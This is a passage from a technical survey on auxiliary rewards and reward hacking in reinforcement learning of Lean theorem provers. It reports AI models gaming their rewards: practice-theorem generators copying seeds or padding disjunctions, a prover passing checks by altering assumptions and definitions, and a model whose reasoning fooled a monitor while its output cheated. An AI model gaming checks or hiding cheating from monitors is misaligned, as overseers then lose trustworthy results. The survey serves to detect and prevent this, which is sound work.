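Besides the bonuses for tactic count and closed goals described earlier, Ji and colleagues tried a bonus for automation, also given only for accepted proofs. It assigns each tactic a power value from a fixed list and averages the values over the proof. Tactics that can replace many manual steps, such as `ring` and `linarith`, have high values. The researchers trained Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B with each bonus in turn and tested it on the 244 theorems of miniF2F, with 32 attempts per theorem. The theorem counts are calculated from the published percentages.

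| Reward | Success | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 63.1% | 154 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% | 167 |
| With tactic-count bonus | 69.2% | 169 |
| With automation bonus | 68.0% | 166 |
| With goals-closed bonus | 67.2% | 164 |

The bonuses changed the result by one to three theorems. In Kim and Yun's evaluations, the standard deviation on the same benchmark reached one percentage point, or more than two theorems. The results therefore do not establish that any of the bonuses helped or hurt.

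Ji and colleagues describe proofs with fewer tactics as better, but their printed formula for the tactic-count reward adds the number of tactics, which favors longer proofs. Either the formula is missing a minus sign or the run rewarded length. A curve of the average number of tactics would show which, but they give no training curves for the bonus runs.

A bonus of this kind can also make some accepted proofs less likely. Suppose a failed attempt earns 0 and an accepted proof earns 1 plus its number of tactics. If one of four attempts fails and the others succeed with 3, 4 and 20 tactics, the rewards are 0, 4, 5 and 21, with a mean of 7.5. The two shorter proofs earn less than the mean, so the update lowers their probability. The pass rate can fall if the model is worse at producing the kind of proof the bonus favours.

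### A discount for likely proofs

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) changed which accepted proofs training reinforces, to address a problem that occurs without any auxiliary reward. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with ordinary GRPO on about 9,600 theorems and measured pass@k on 200 held-out ones. Training clearly improved pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but for large k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

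Gains in pass@1 and pass@512 come from different theorems. Suppose training raises the chance of proving a theorem in one attempt by a fifth. If the chance was 50 per cent, pass@1 rises by 10 points, while pass@512 was already almost 100 per cent. If the chance was 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 per cent. Training must therefore reinforce rare proofs to improve pass@512. He and colleagues compared the probabilities of accepted proofs before and after GRPO training. GRPO usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the rarest ones.

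Their remedy ranks the 32 attempts at a theorem from most probable (1) to least probable (32). An accepted proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (32 − rank)/32,

and a failure earns 0. The paper calls this an unlikeliness reward, but it works as a discount: the rarest proof keeps its full reward of 1 and the most probable one earns about 0.76.

The discount is hard to game. A failed attempt earns nothing. The ranks always run from 1 to 32, so the model cannot raise the average rank, and one attempt can rank as rarer only if others rank as more common.

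However, the discount can work against likely proofs of easy theorems. He and colleagues state that the verdict still determines the direction of each update, but their formula does not guarantee this. If the accepted proofs are spread evenly over the ranks, the mean reward is about 0.88 times the pass rate. Above a pass rate of about 86 per cent, the most probable accepted proof receives a reward below the mean, and the update makes it less likely. This may help explain why the discount slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2 but substantially improved pass@k for large k.

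The team also counted how many of the 9,600 training theorems each model solved during a single pass through the data.

| Training | Theorems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch and a stronger KL penalty | 8,008 |
| The same settings plus the discount | 8,065 |

The full recipe solved 205 more theorems than ordinary GRPO, but only 57 more than a run with the same settings except the discount, so most of the gain on this measure did not require the discount. Strengthening only the KL penalty prevented the decline in pass@k but improved little on the original model.

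A fall in pass@512 is therefore weak evidence that a prover trained with auxiliary reward is gaming that reward, because training on the kernel's verdict alone can also cause a fall. The plain pass rate may be rising at the same time.

### Declines without gaming

The way the loss is averaged can also make training collapse. In their main experiments, Ji and colleagues gave every token in a group of attempts equal weight. In a comparison run with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, they averaged the loss within each attempt and then across attempts, as GRPO does, and training collapsed. This method gives each token in a 10,000-token attempt a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token attempt. Their explanation, which doesn't involve auxiliary reward, is that long attempts contain much of the reasoning the model needs to learn but provided only a weak learning signal.

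A gap between training and held-out results can also arise without gaming. During the stable run with the same model, the reward and the score on a sample of training theorems both rose. On miniF2F, success within 32 attempts increased from 75.6 to 76.6 per cent, or by about two theorems. But on ProverBench, a set of 325 theorems from competitions and textbooks, it fell from 49.0 to 47.8 per cent, or by about four. The reward depended mainly on whether Lean accepted the proof, and the model had learned the required format before reinforcement learning began, so improvement on the training theorems probably carried over poorly to new ones.

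### A second model that invents practice theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, separated the auxiliary reward from the prover almost completely. Their aim was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, many of them too hard for the prover at first. A second model invents easier practice theorems, and a third, called the Guide, judges them. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each round has four steps:

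1. For every unsolved target, the inventor writes one related practice theorem.
2. The prover makes eight attempts at each target and each practice theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The prover learns from accepted proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The inventor learns from a separate reward for its practice theorems.

The inventor's reward is (1 − s) × G, where s is the share of attempts that solve the practice theorem and G is the Guide's score. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. The Guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for no redundant premises. For a theorem solved in two of eight attempts with a Guide score of 6, the inventor earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 before the team rescales the rewards within the batch.

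The inventor's reward is a proxy meant to track how much the practice theorems help the prover with the targets. Bailey and colleagues plot this reward beside the prover's pass@8 on the targets, and both rise over the run. Among these Lean projects, this comes closest to a proxy–gold plot. But the targets are also training theorems, so the plot does not measure success on new ones.

The team then removed the Guide, leaving only 1 − s as the reward. Later in the run, the inventor began to produce far more practice theorems that the prover could learn from. More than 80 per cent of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets, and their conclusions were on average nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. Such theorems probably earned a high reward because the prover has to find which of many alternatives it can prove, and so succeeds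 only sometimes. They did not help it solve more targets. The estimated long-run share of solved targets was 65.5 per cent without the Guide and 67.1 per cent with it.

This is a clear case of gaming, but the measured harm was modest. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the estimate by a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty. Even with the exploitable reward, the version without the Guide solved more targets than a version with an untrained inventor, and more than ordinary reinforcement learning without practice theorems. But in a version where the inventor also did not see the unsolved targets, the practice theorems brought no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

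Two features of the experiment limit the conclusions. First, the main measure counts a target as solved for the rest of the run once the prover has solved it. The measure can therefore level off but never fall, so it could not show overoptimization even if the prover forgot earlier proofs. Second, Bailey and colleagues refined the Guide's instructions after reading practice theorems from a long test run. The instructions give a score of zero to conclusions with many unrelated alternatives, so the low share of such conclusions under the Guide is partly built in and does not rule out other kinds of gaming.

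The inventor's reward can also collapse because the prover changes. When the team trained the prover with CISPO, a group-based method related to GRPO, its output soon became almost deterministic. The prover then solved most practice theorems either every time or never, so the inventor earned hardly any reward to learn from.

### Practice theorems copied from their source

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses the same 3,323 targets but gives the inventor a seed, which is a theorem the prover has already solved. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the prover's gradient on a proof of the practice theorem and its gradient on the proof of the seed. It is highest when training on either proof would change the prover's weights in the same direction. Only practice theorems that the prover solves in some but not all attempts are eligible, and the easiest ones are excluded as before.

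A simple way to earn this reward is to copy the seed. If the seed is the theorem `shifted_line` from the beginning of this subject, renaming f to g and t to x gives a formally different statement with practically the same proof, so the gradients are nearly identical. The team measured token overlap by dividing the number of distinct tokens that the practice theorem and its seed share by the number that occur in either. They counted an overlap above 0.8 as a copy. By round 75, 96 per cent of eligible practice theorems were copies. In a control run that rewarded only difficulty, the share had fallen below 1 per cent by round 40.

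The team then multiplied the cosine by 1 minus the overlap, so an exact copy scores zero. It also tried this novelty factor without the cosine. The table compares each version with the difficulty reward.

| Inventor's reward | Copies at round 115 | Average difference in targets solved, rounds 15 to 115 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

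The prover that copied heavily did no worse than the one trained with the difficulty reward, although copying may have kept it from doing better. The novelty reward eliminated copying but gave the worst result. A measure of gaming therefore cannot replace the count of solved targets.

All the differences are small compared with the 3,323 targets, and each version was run only once. By round 150, the prover had solved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The team also reports that the prover reached 2,010 with 40 per cent less computing time under the combined reward. This saving is compatible with a lead of only 21 theorems because new solutions come slowly late in a run. As in the work of Bailey and colleagues, the count is cumulative, so it cannot fall.

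### Which curves the teams published

Gaming is documented only in the inventor runs. In both cases, the teams identified it from the practice theorems, not from a widening gap between a proxy curve and a gold curve.

| Run | Published | Missing from the main results | Gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Yun | Verdict, tactic score and length during training; final held-out results | Held-out curve, KL distance, time-outs | Untested; stable length counts against stopping short |
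| Ji and colleagues, main runs | Total reward, score on a training sample, length | Separate format reward, held-out curve | Untested |
| Ji and colleagues, bonus runs | Final miniF2F results | All training curves | Impossible for failed proofs, otherwise untested |
| He and colleagues | Final held-out pass@k, number of different proofs during training | Size of the discount, held-out curve | Impossible for failed proofs |
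| Bailey and colleagues, with Guide | Inventor's reward, pass@8 on targets | Held-out theorems, KL distance | None of the known kind |
| Bailey and colleagues, without Guide | Form of practice theorems, cumulative targets solved | Inventor's reward, pass@8 on targets | Shown |
| *CompassPlay*, cosine only | Share of copies, average difference in targets solved | Inventor's reward, held-out theorems | Shown |

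## When the pass rate itself is wrong

Comparing auxiliary reward with the pass rate works only if the recorded successes are real proofs. If the software that scores attempts checks too little, a model can learn to write files that pass without proving the theorem. The auxiliary reward and the recorded pass rate may then rise together, which looks like healthy training. Testing on held-out theorems may not reveal this if the same software scores them, because a trick that works on one theorem often works on others.

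### A run in which most successes were false

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a training run in which the pass rate was wrong in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. The prover, built by the Chinese company Meituan, has 560 billion parameters and writes proofs in Lean. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, its pass rate on the training theorems rose so abruptly that the team investigated.

The scoring software checked that Lean compiled the file and that the target theorem still matched the original. It let the prover edit the rest of the file because many honest proofs need helper lemmas and definitions, but the prover learned to misuse this freedom. The team sorted the cheating into nine patterns. Each leaves the original theorem unproved and changes something else, such as the assumptions, the meaning of a term in the theorem, or which parts of the file Lean processes.

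To repair the reward, the team wrote a program that converts each file into a syntax tree and compares it with the original problem. They then resumed training from step 80 with this check in place. They also generated proofs for 1,024 training cases with both the cheating model and the repaired one, and scored them under increasingly strict checks.

| Checks passed | Cheating model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
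| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Syntax tree also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model is 29 percentage points ahead under the original two checks. It is 21 points behind with the syntax-tree check, and 713 of its 999 recorded successes are false.

GRPO gives a false success the same advantage as a genuine one. But learning a genuine proof helps mainly with similar theorems, while a trick that does not depend on the theorem's content can work on almost any theorem. This probably explains why the pass rate rose so fast.

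The table does not include the model at step 80, so it cannot show whether cheating reduced the number of genuine proofs or only kept it from growing. The comparison also favours the repaired model, because only that model had trained against the syntax-tree check. If it had found a trick that the check misses, the trick would count as a success.

The new check still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 apparent successes. Some of the cheating may have carried over from step 80, when the surge was already under way. The check may also reject some legitimate proofs.

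### What "no errors" can mean

Scoring software usually runs Lean on the file and looks for error messages and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A file with neither can still fail to prove the theorem in several ways.

| What happened | What the kernel did | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proof is complete | Accepted the stated theorem | |
| Lean dropped the theorem without reporting an error | Never saw the theorem | Asking Lean for the theorem afterwards |
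| The proof hides a gap | Accepted the theorem with the gap recorded as an axiom | Listing the theorem's axioms |
| The file adds an unproved assumption | Accepted a theorem that depends on it | Listing the axioms and comparing the statement |
| The file changes a definition | Accepted a different theorem with the same wording | Comparing the whole file with the original |
| The formal statement misrepresents the problem | Accepted the stated theorem | Reading the statement |

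Only the first and last rows are kernel-verified success, meaning that the kernel accepted a proof of the stated theorem. In the other four, the compiler reported no error but the model did not prove that theorem. The kernel may have worked correctly in all four, since it checks whatever it is given. The scoring software has to confirm that the kernel was given the right theorem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that led to the second case. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches the library could leave a gap in a proof without recording an error. In certain circumstances Lean then abandoned the theorem before it reached the kernel, without giving the usual warning about a gap. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. One was for a miniF2F problem, and the other two were by the 7-billion-parameter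 model for problems from PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition.

The Lean community has since released a stricter checker called comparator. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some risky tactics. One of these proves goals by running compiled code, so its results depend on the whole compiler being correct as well as the kernel. According to the survey, comparator does not solve every problem. The library-search bug, for example, arises at a lower level. The survey therefore also recommends using a corrected version of Lean and checking each theorem's axioms.

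### An audit of every compiled proof

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much hidden gaps can inflate a benchmark result. They tested three provers on four benchmarks. For every proof that compiled, they used Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on. A proof with a hidden gap depends on the axiom Lean uses for `sorry`, even if `sorry` does not appear in the file.

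The experiment compared two ways of using a fixed number of attempts per problem. Plain sampling generates complete proofs independently. Tree search proposes next steps in ordinary language, writes proofs that follow each one, and spends more attempts on the branches that score best. The table shows how many of PutnamBench's 659 problems DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B appeared to solve.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
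| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31 and 44 per cent of the apparent solutions and reversed a comparison between two models. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had appeared to solve 44 problems to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's 36. After the audit, it trailed 25 to 36.

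Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search method, and their figures give little reason to. With 128 attempts, 43 per cent of the apparent solutions from tree search were false, compared with 44 per cent from plain sampling. Each PutnamBench count also comes from a single run. Tree search could still plausibly encourage false proofs. A branch's score includes the share of its attempts that compile, so a false success leads to more attempts on that branch.

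Under plain sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five recorded solutions but only one genuine one. When a problem is too hard for a model, false proofs may be the only successes it can find, so a newly solved hard theorem deserves a closer check than another proof of an easy one.

The problem occurred with only one model on one benchmark. The audit found no hidden gaps in successful proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, or in any model's successful proofs on miniF2F and two physics benchmarks. The study did not train any model, so it shows how false proofs distort a measurement but not how a model learns to write them.

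Vamshi and Yang link the false proofs to the same library-search tactic as Ammanamanchi and colleagues do. They used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the correction. The survey describes theorems that Lean dropped, whereas in the audit the theorems existed and Lean listed the gap among their axioms. A team should therefore check that the theorem exists and that its axioms are acceptable.

### When compiling is the whole reward

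None of these checks helps if the formal statement is wrong. This matters most in autoformalization, where a model translates an ordinary mathematical statement into Lean. The model writes only the statement, so Lean can confirm that it is well formed but not that it has the intended meaning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used this task to study reward hacking in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder with GRPO for 1,000 steps on problems from ProofNet. The proxy reward depended only on whether the Lean statement compiled. A separate language model supplied the gold signal by judging whether the statement was faithful to the original.

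A trivial statement unrelated to the problem compiles easily and receives the full reward. During training, the share of statements that compiled but were not faithful rose. The compile rate alone could not have shown this, because it counts such statements as successes.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a second language model, used as a monitor, could detect the cheating from the trained model's written reasoning. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply during training, even when the reward did not depend on its judgement. The reasoning often looked like a genuine attempt at the task, while the final answer exploited the reward. When they added a reward for convincing the monitor that the model was not cheating, cheating grew more slowly but the monitor became even less accurate.

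Adding a reward for reasoning that makes the final answer more predictable substantially reduced cheating in the Lean task but did not eliminate it. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for checking its output.

The experiment's gold signal is a language model and can be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well language models find errors in formal statements, using 92 labelled problems and six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. Such a model can select statements for people to read, but the number of errors it reports is not a reliable count.

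### Faulty statements in a prover's data

The statements a prover is given can also be faulty. In one problem from the benchmark CombiBench, since corrected, a sequence had a minimal period N. The formal statement required that no smaller number be a period, but did not exclude 0, which always satisfies Lean's definition of a period. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. The kernel would correctly accept a short proof that had nothing to do with the problem.

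Faulty problem statements can also lower the pass rate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems whose statements were unprovable, and neither prover solved any. After the statements were corrected by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

An unprovable theorem in a held-out test lowers every checkpoint's score equally, so it barely affects comparisons between them. It can do more harm in training, where no proof attempt can succeed and only the auxiliary reward determines the update. Teams that use auxiliary reward therefore have another reason to remove theorems the model never proves, or at least to check that they are provable.

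### A third curve

These cases suggest plotting the pass rate under a stricter check alongside the auxiliary reward and the recorded pass rate. The procedure below is inferred from these cases, and none of the four studies tested it for monitoring a training run.

The strict check can be too slow to run on every attempt, because a sample is enough. At each checkpoint, the team draws a random sample of recorded successes and, for each one:

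1. compares the whole file with the original problem,
2. confirms that the theorem exists and lists its axioms,
3. checks the proof again with a separate program, such as an independent implementation of the kernel.

If P is the recorded pass rate and f is the share of sampled successes that fail, the strict pass rate is approximately

P(1 − f).

Here f estimates q, the error share in Moya and colleagues, which cannot be determined from the ordinary verdicts. The formula assumes that the strict check never accepts an attempt that the ordinary check rejects. If it can accept such attempts, the sample must also include some that the ordinary check rejected.

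The following numbers are invented.

| Training step | Mean auxiliary reward | Recorded pass rate | Sampled successes that fail | Strict pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 3% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| 400 | 0.60 | 55% | 35% | 36% |
| 600 | 0.75 | 80% | 70% | 24% |

The auxiliary reward and the recorded pass rate both rise throughout training, so comparing them gives no reason to stop. But the strict pass rate peaks around step 200 and ends lower than it began.

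A small sample of recorded successes can reveal that many are false. If 5 per cent are false, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one. In Wang and colleagues' run, a sample of 50 from step 100 would have included about 36. Ruling out a small problem takes more checks. If none of 300 sampled successes fails, the false share is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At a minute per check, 300 checks take five hours on one machine.

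Both figures assume independent attempts, so the sample should cover many theorems. A separate sample from theorems the model has just solved for the first time would also be useful, since the PutnamBench audit suggests false proofs may be more common there.

### What the gap means

The gap between the recorded and strict pass rates is P × f, the share of all attempts that are recorded as successes but fail the strict check. In the example, the gap is 56 percentage points at step 600. Its trend is more informative than its level, as with the exploitation rate.

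A gap that is there from the start and stays constant may come from differences between the two checks. The strict check may have a shorter time limit, or run on a different version of Lean and its library, Mathlib. Vamshi and Yang cite a measurement in which the same prover solved 90 per cent of miniF2F with one version of Mathlib but 80 per cent with a later one. A team that recorded successes with the earlier version and rechecked them with the later one could see a large gap without any cheating. Using the same version for both checks avoids this.

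A widening gap between the recorded and strict pass rates means the model is producing more attempts on which the two checks disagree. If the strict rate is still rising, the model is making real progress, but less than the recorded rate suggests. If the strict rate is flat or falling, the model is exploiting the check behind the recorded rate.

The team should still read some of the rejected files before concluding that the model is cheating, because the prover may have started to use a legitimate tactic that the strict check forbids. If the model is cheating, the remedy is to repair the reward and return to a checkpoint from before the gap opened. The third curve helps to find that checkpoint, whereas a surge in the recorded pass rate may become visible only after the model has learned to cheat.

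A gap of zero shows only that the two checks agree. Both may miss the same errors, and both will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated statement. People have to check the meaning of the statements separately, by reading a sample of them.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest possible verification in the reward itself. This blocks known tricks, but the model then trains against the stricter check and may find its weaknesses too. A team should therefore include in the reward every check that is practical to run, except for at least one that works differently, which it should keep separate. For example, it could compare syntax trees on every attempt and use an independent kernel only on the sample.

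## Which patterns indicate gaming

The auxiliary reward and the pass rate may diverge even when a team has rechecked a sample of recorded successes and is confident that they are real proofs. The shape of the curves rarely shows why, because harder theorems, a badly tuned optimizer or a short time limit can produce the same shape as gaming. The team needs a test whose result would depend on which explanation is correct.

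### Six patterns

| Pattern | Gaming explanation | Innocent explanation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary reward up, pass rate flat | The model collects credit in failed attempts | Useful steps do not yet add up to full proofs, or the theorems have become harder | Split the reward by outcome on fixed theorems, then let another prover finish the partial proofs |
| Pass rate peaks and falls | Credit-earning attempts displace finished proofs | Harder theorems, unstable optimization or more time-outs | Outcome-only control run; recheck timed-out attempts with a longer limit |
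| Sudden jump in auxiliary reward | The model has found a loophole | The model has learned the output format, or someone changed the reward code | Rescore old attempts with the current code; read the best-paid failures |
| Training pass rate up, held-out flat | The model exploits faulty training statements or a weak check | It has learned something specific to the training theorems | Strict check of training successes; fresh theorems from the same source |
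| pass@1 up, pass@k flat | The auxiliary reward favours one style of proof | Ordinary loss of diversity, or pass@k is already near its ceiling | Outcome-only control run; count different proofs |
| Auxiliary reward down, proofs up | The model has found a trick that fools the verdict | Proofs have become shorter, so they earn less credit per attempt | Strict check; split by outcome |

The table is partly inference, because most of the experiments behind it come from outside theorem proving. The two explanations in a row can both be true.

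Gaming can begin without a jump in reward. In the access-rule experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the gap between the sufficiency reward and the true reward widened from the first steps. A jump can be harmless if it comes from a format reward, which should rise to its maximum and stay there.

### Splitting the auxiliary reward by outcome

The most useful test needs only data that the training loop already has. Let p be the pass rate, A_pass the mean auxiliary reward of accepted attempts, and A_fail the mean auxiliary reward of rejected ones. The overall mean is

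A = p·A_pass + (1 − p)·A_fail.

If the reward is the share of valid tactics, A_pass is 1, because every tactic in an accepted proof is valid. The following numbers are invented.

| Case | p | A_fail | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| More proofs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| More credit for failures | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.685 |

When the model proves more theorems, A rises from 0.44 to 0.51 without any gaming, because accepted proofs receive more credit than failures. When failures start to receive more credit, A rises to 0.64 although the model has proved nothing new. A plot of A alone would make the run without new proofs look better.

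If several quantities change together, the team can divide the change in A between two checkpoints into three parts:

ΔA = Δp·(A_pass − A_fail) + p·ΔA_pass + (1 − p)·ΔA_fail.

Here Δ is the change between the two checkpoints, and each other quantity is the average of its values at those checkpoints. In the last row of the table, A has risen by 0.245 since the start. New proofs account for 0.0575 of this and failures for the other 0.1875, about three quarters of the total.

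The split is reliable only if the theorems stay the same. Suppose the model proves easy theorems in 50 per cent of attempts and hard ones in 5 per cent. Its failed attempts earn 0.2 on easy theorems and 0.6 on hard ones, because longer proofs leave room for more valid steps. If the share of easy theorems in a batch drops from 70 to 30 per cent and the model doesn't change, the pass rate falls from 36.5 to 18.5 per cent, A_fail rises from 0.38 to 0.53, and even A rises slightly. On the curves, this would look like serious gaming.

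Even with fixed theorems, the set of failed attempts changes as the model improves. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed, 20 are near misses that earn 0.8, and 60 are poor attempts that earn 0.13, then A_fail, the mean reward of the failed attempts, is 0.30. If half of the near misses become proofs, A_fail drops to 0.23, although no attempt has become worse. Padding in other failed attempts could cancel this drop and go unnoticed. The team can avoid the problem by also calculating A_fail on theorems that the model did not prove at either checkpoint, where gaming is also most likely to appear.

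### Why more credit for failures does not prove gaming

A rise in A_fail calls for investigation, but A_fail can also rise because the model is learning to prove theorems. Suppose a proof needs ten independent steps. If the model gets each step right with probability s, it completes the proof with probability s¹⁰.

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance of a complete proof |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
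| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

Between 50 and 70 per cent, the model gets much better at individual steps, but the pass rate hardly moves. A team that stopped training there would miss most of the proofs. But a model that adds valid but useless steps can produce the same early curve.

To separate these cases, the team can test whether the partial proofs have become easier to finish:

1. Take failed attempts at the same theorems from an early and a late checkpoint.
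2. Cut each attempt off just before its first error.
3. Let a fixed prover, such as the starting model, try to complete each one 16 times.
4. Compare how often Lean accepts the result.

If completions rise from 2 to 6 per cent, the later attempts contain real progress. If A_fail rises but completions do not, the extra credit probably comes from steps that do not help. With 200 partial proofs from each checkpoint, the test takes 6,400 attempts, fewer than in one of Ren and colleagues' training batches.

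The test estimates the probability that the current partial proof leads to a valid one. Kim and Yun treat this probability as an ideal measure of progress in their theoretical discussion but do not estimate it. The estimate depends on which prover finishes the proof. A weak prover may fail to complete a good partial proof, so a negative result is less conclusive than a positive one.

### Control runs and switching the reward off

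Useless steps count as gaming only if the model learned them because of the auxiliary reward. An outcome-only control run tests this by using the same starting model, theorems, settings and random seed without the auxiliary reward. If useless steps become equally common in the control run, the auxiliary reward is not needed to explain them. A fall in pass@k needs the same comparison, because He and colleagues observed one with the kernel's verdict as the only reward.

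A single pair of runs can be misleading. In the repeated experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a run that rewarded only the correct decision ended 0.019 below its control with one random seed and 0.094 below with another. The larger loss matched the one the sufficiency reward caused with the same seed, but the two rewards failed in different ways. The decision reward was already at its maximum and had mostly stopped producing updates.

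A control run also cannot separate gaming from other harm, because an auxiliary reward can reduce performance without the model learning to game it. When Kim and Yun credited each tactic with later rewards as well as its own, optimization became unstable. The resulting model proved 57.5 per cent of miniF2F within 64 attempts, compared with 59.2 per cent for their standard version.

A full control run doubles the compute needed for training. A test that needs less compute is to continue training twice from a saved checkpoint, once with the auxiliary term and once with λ = 0. Both branches should start with the same weights and optimizer state and use the same sequence of theorems. If the pass rate recovers only in the branch without the term, the term was lowering it. This test does not fully replace a control run, because it can't show which proofs the model would have learned before the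 checkpoint without the auxiliary reward.

The team should judge this test by the pass rate, not by how quickly padding disappears. On theorems that the model never proves, every attempt gets a reward of zero once the auxiliary reward is switched off. GRPO then provides no training signal against padding, so the padding may persist.

Another test is to increase the weight of the auxiliary reward, since damage from gaming would often grow with it. Kim and Yun changed the penalty from −0.1 to −0.5 for tactics from the first error onwards. The miniF2F result stayed at 59.2 per cent, and the ProofNet result fell from 19.0 to 18.6 per cent, which is within sampling error. This is mild evidence against gaming, but it concerns a penalty, which gives the model less to gain than a positive reward does.

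### Counting steps and reading failures

Gaming usually changes what the model writes, so a few counts can locate it. For accepted and rejected attempts separately, the team can record:

- the number of tactics,
- the share that repeat an earlier tactic,
- the share that leave the proof state unchanged,
- the share of attempts that reach the length or time limit.

A count used to detect padding has to measure what the reward credits. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the number of features cited showed the padding within the first third of training, while word counts never did. For a prover that earns credit per valid tactic, the number of tactics is therefore more informative than the number of tokens.

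A high count does not prove padding. One accepted proof from Kim and Yun's trained model, for an inequality from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, first establishes four intermediate facts, three of which never appear by name again. Those three may still have helped, because the tactic `nlinarith` automatically searches the available hypotheses. Deleting each fact in turn and rerunning Lean would show which ones the proof needs.

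Reading the rejected attempts with the highest auxiliary reward can reveal a trick that nobody thought to count. The team should also read a random sample of failures, because the highest scorers are not typical, and compare both sets with failures from the starting model. Coherent text with a recurring excess suggests gaming, while general confusion suggests a noisy reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives an example of each from late in training. The model trained on the sufficiency reward wrote a fluent but padded explanation. The model trained on a reward with random errors in 30 per cent of features invoked two different rules and contradicted itself about whether the request was allowed.

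Mahmoud and colleagues did this on a larger scale. For each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, a language model wrote one sentence explaining the training judge's mistake, and the team grouped these explanations into types. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A prover team could group failures by their final error message and most repeated tactic. It should track the number in each group as well as the proportions, because gaming can become more common while the proportions stay the same.

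### Innocent causes in the training log

Several innocent explanations have their own signs in the log.

**Unstable optimization.** A fall in both the auxiliary reward and the pass rate points towards the optimizer or a change of theorems, because exact gradient ascent on K + λA would not lower both. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the model with random errors in 15 per cent of features ended with a true reward of 0.083 under early, unstable settings and 0.678 under the final ones. He et al. found a published learning rate unstable for their prover and cut it to a fifth of that value. A log of gradient sizes helps to identify such cases.

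A flat pass rate can also mean that the software is not changing the model. One GRPO library tried for the access-rule experiments produced checkpoints identical to the starting model without reporting an error. A check added later tests whether the first update has a non-zero gradient and changes at least one weight.

Training can saturate on easy problems, leaving GRPO with nothing to learn from even if the reward is perfect. When the same team trained on real access policies, the model already scored 0.759, and 85 of 150 steps with the exact reward produced no update. A prover team should separately log the share of groups in which the verdict varies and the share in which the auxiliary reward varies.

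**Time-outs.** Moya and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but a verifier with a time limit rejects valid proofs that take too long to check. The share of valid proofs is then the recorded pass rate plus the share of attempts that are valid but too slow. If the recorded rate falls from 40 to 36 per cent while valid but slow proofs increase from 1 to 6 per cent of attempts, the share of valid proofs has risen from 41 to 42 per cent. Rechecking a sample of timed-out attempts with a longer limit reveals these slow proofs.

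The time limit also affects what the model learns. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, since even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it. Limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, possibly because they pushed the model towards shorter proofs. However, an increase in time-outs may sometimes indicate gaming, because the way time-outs are scored could teach a model to stall.

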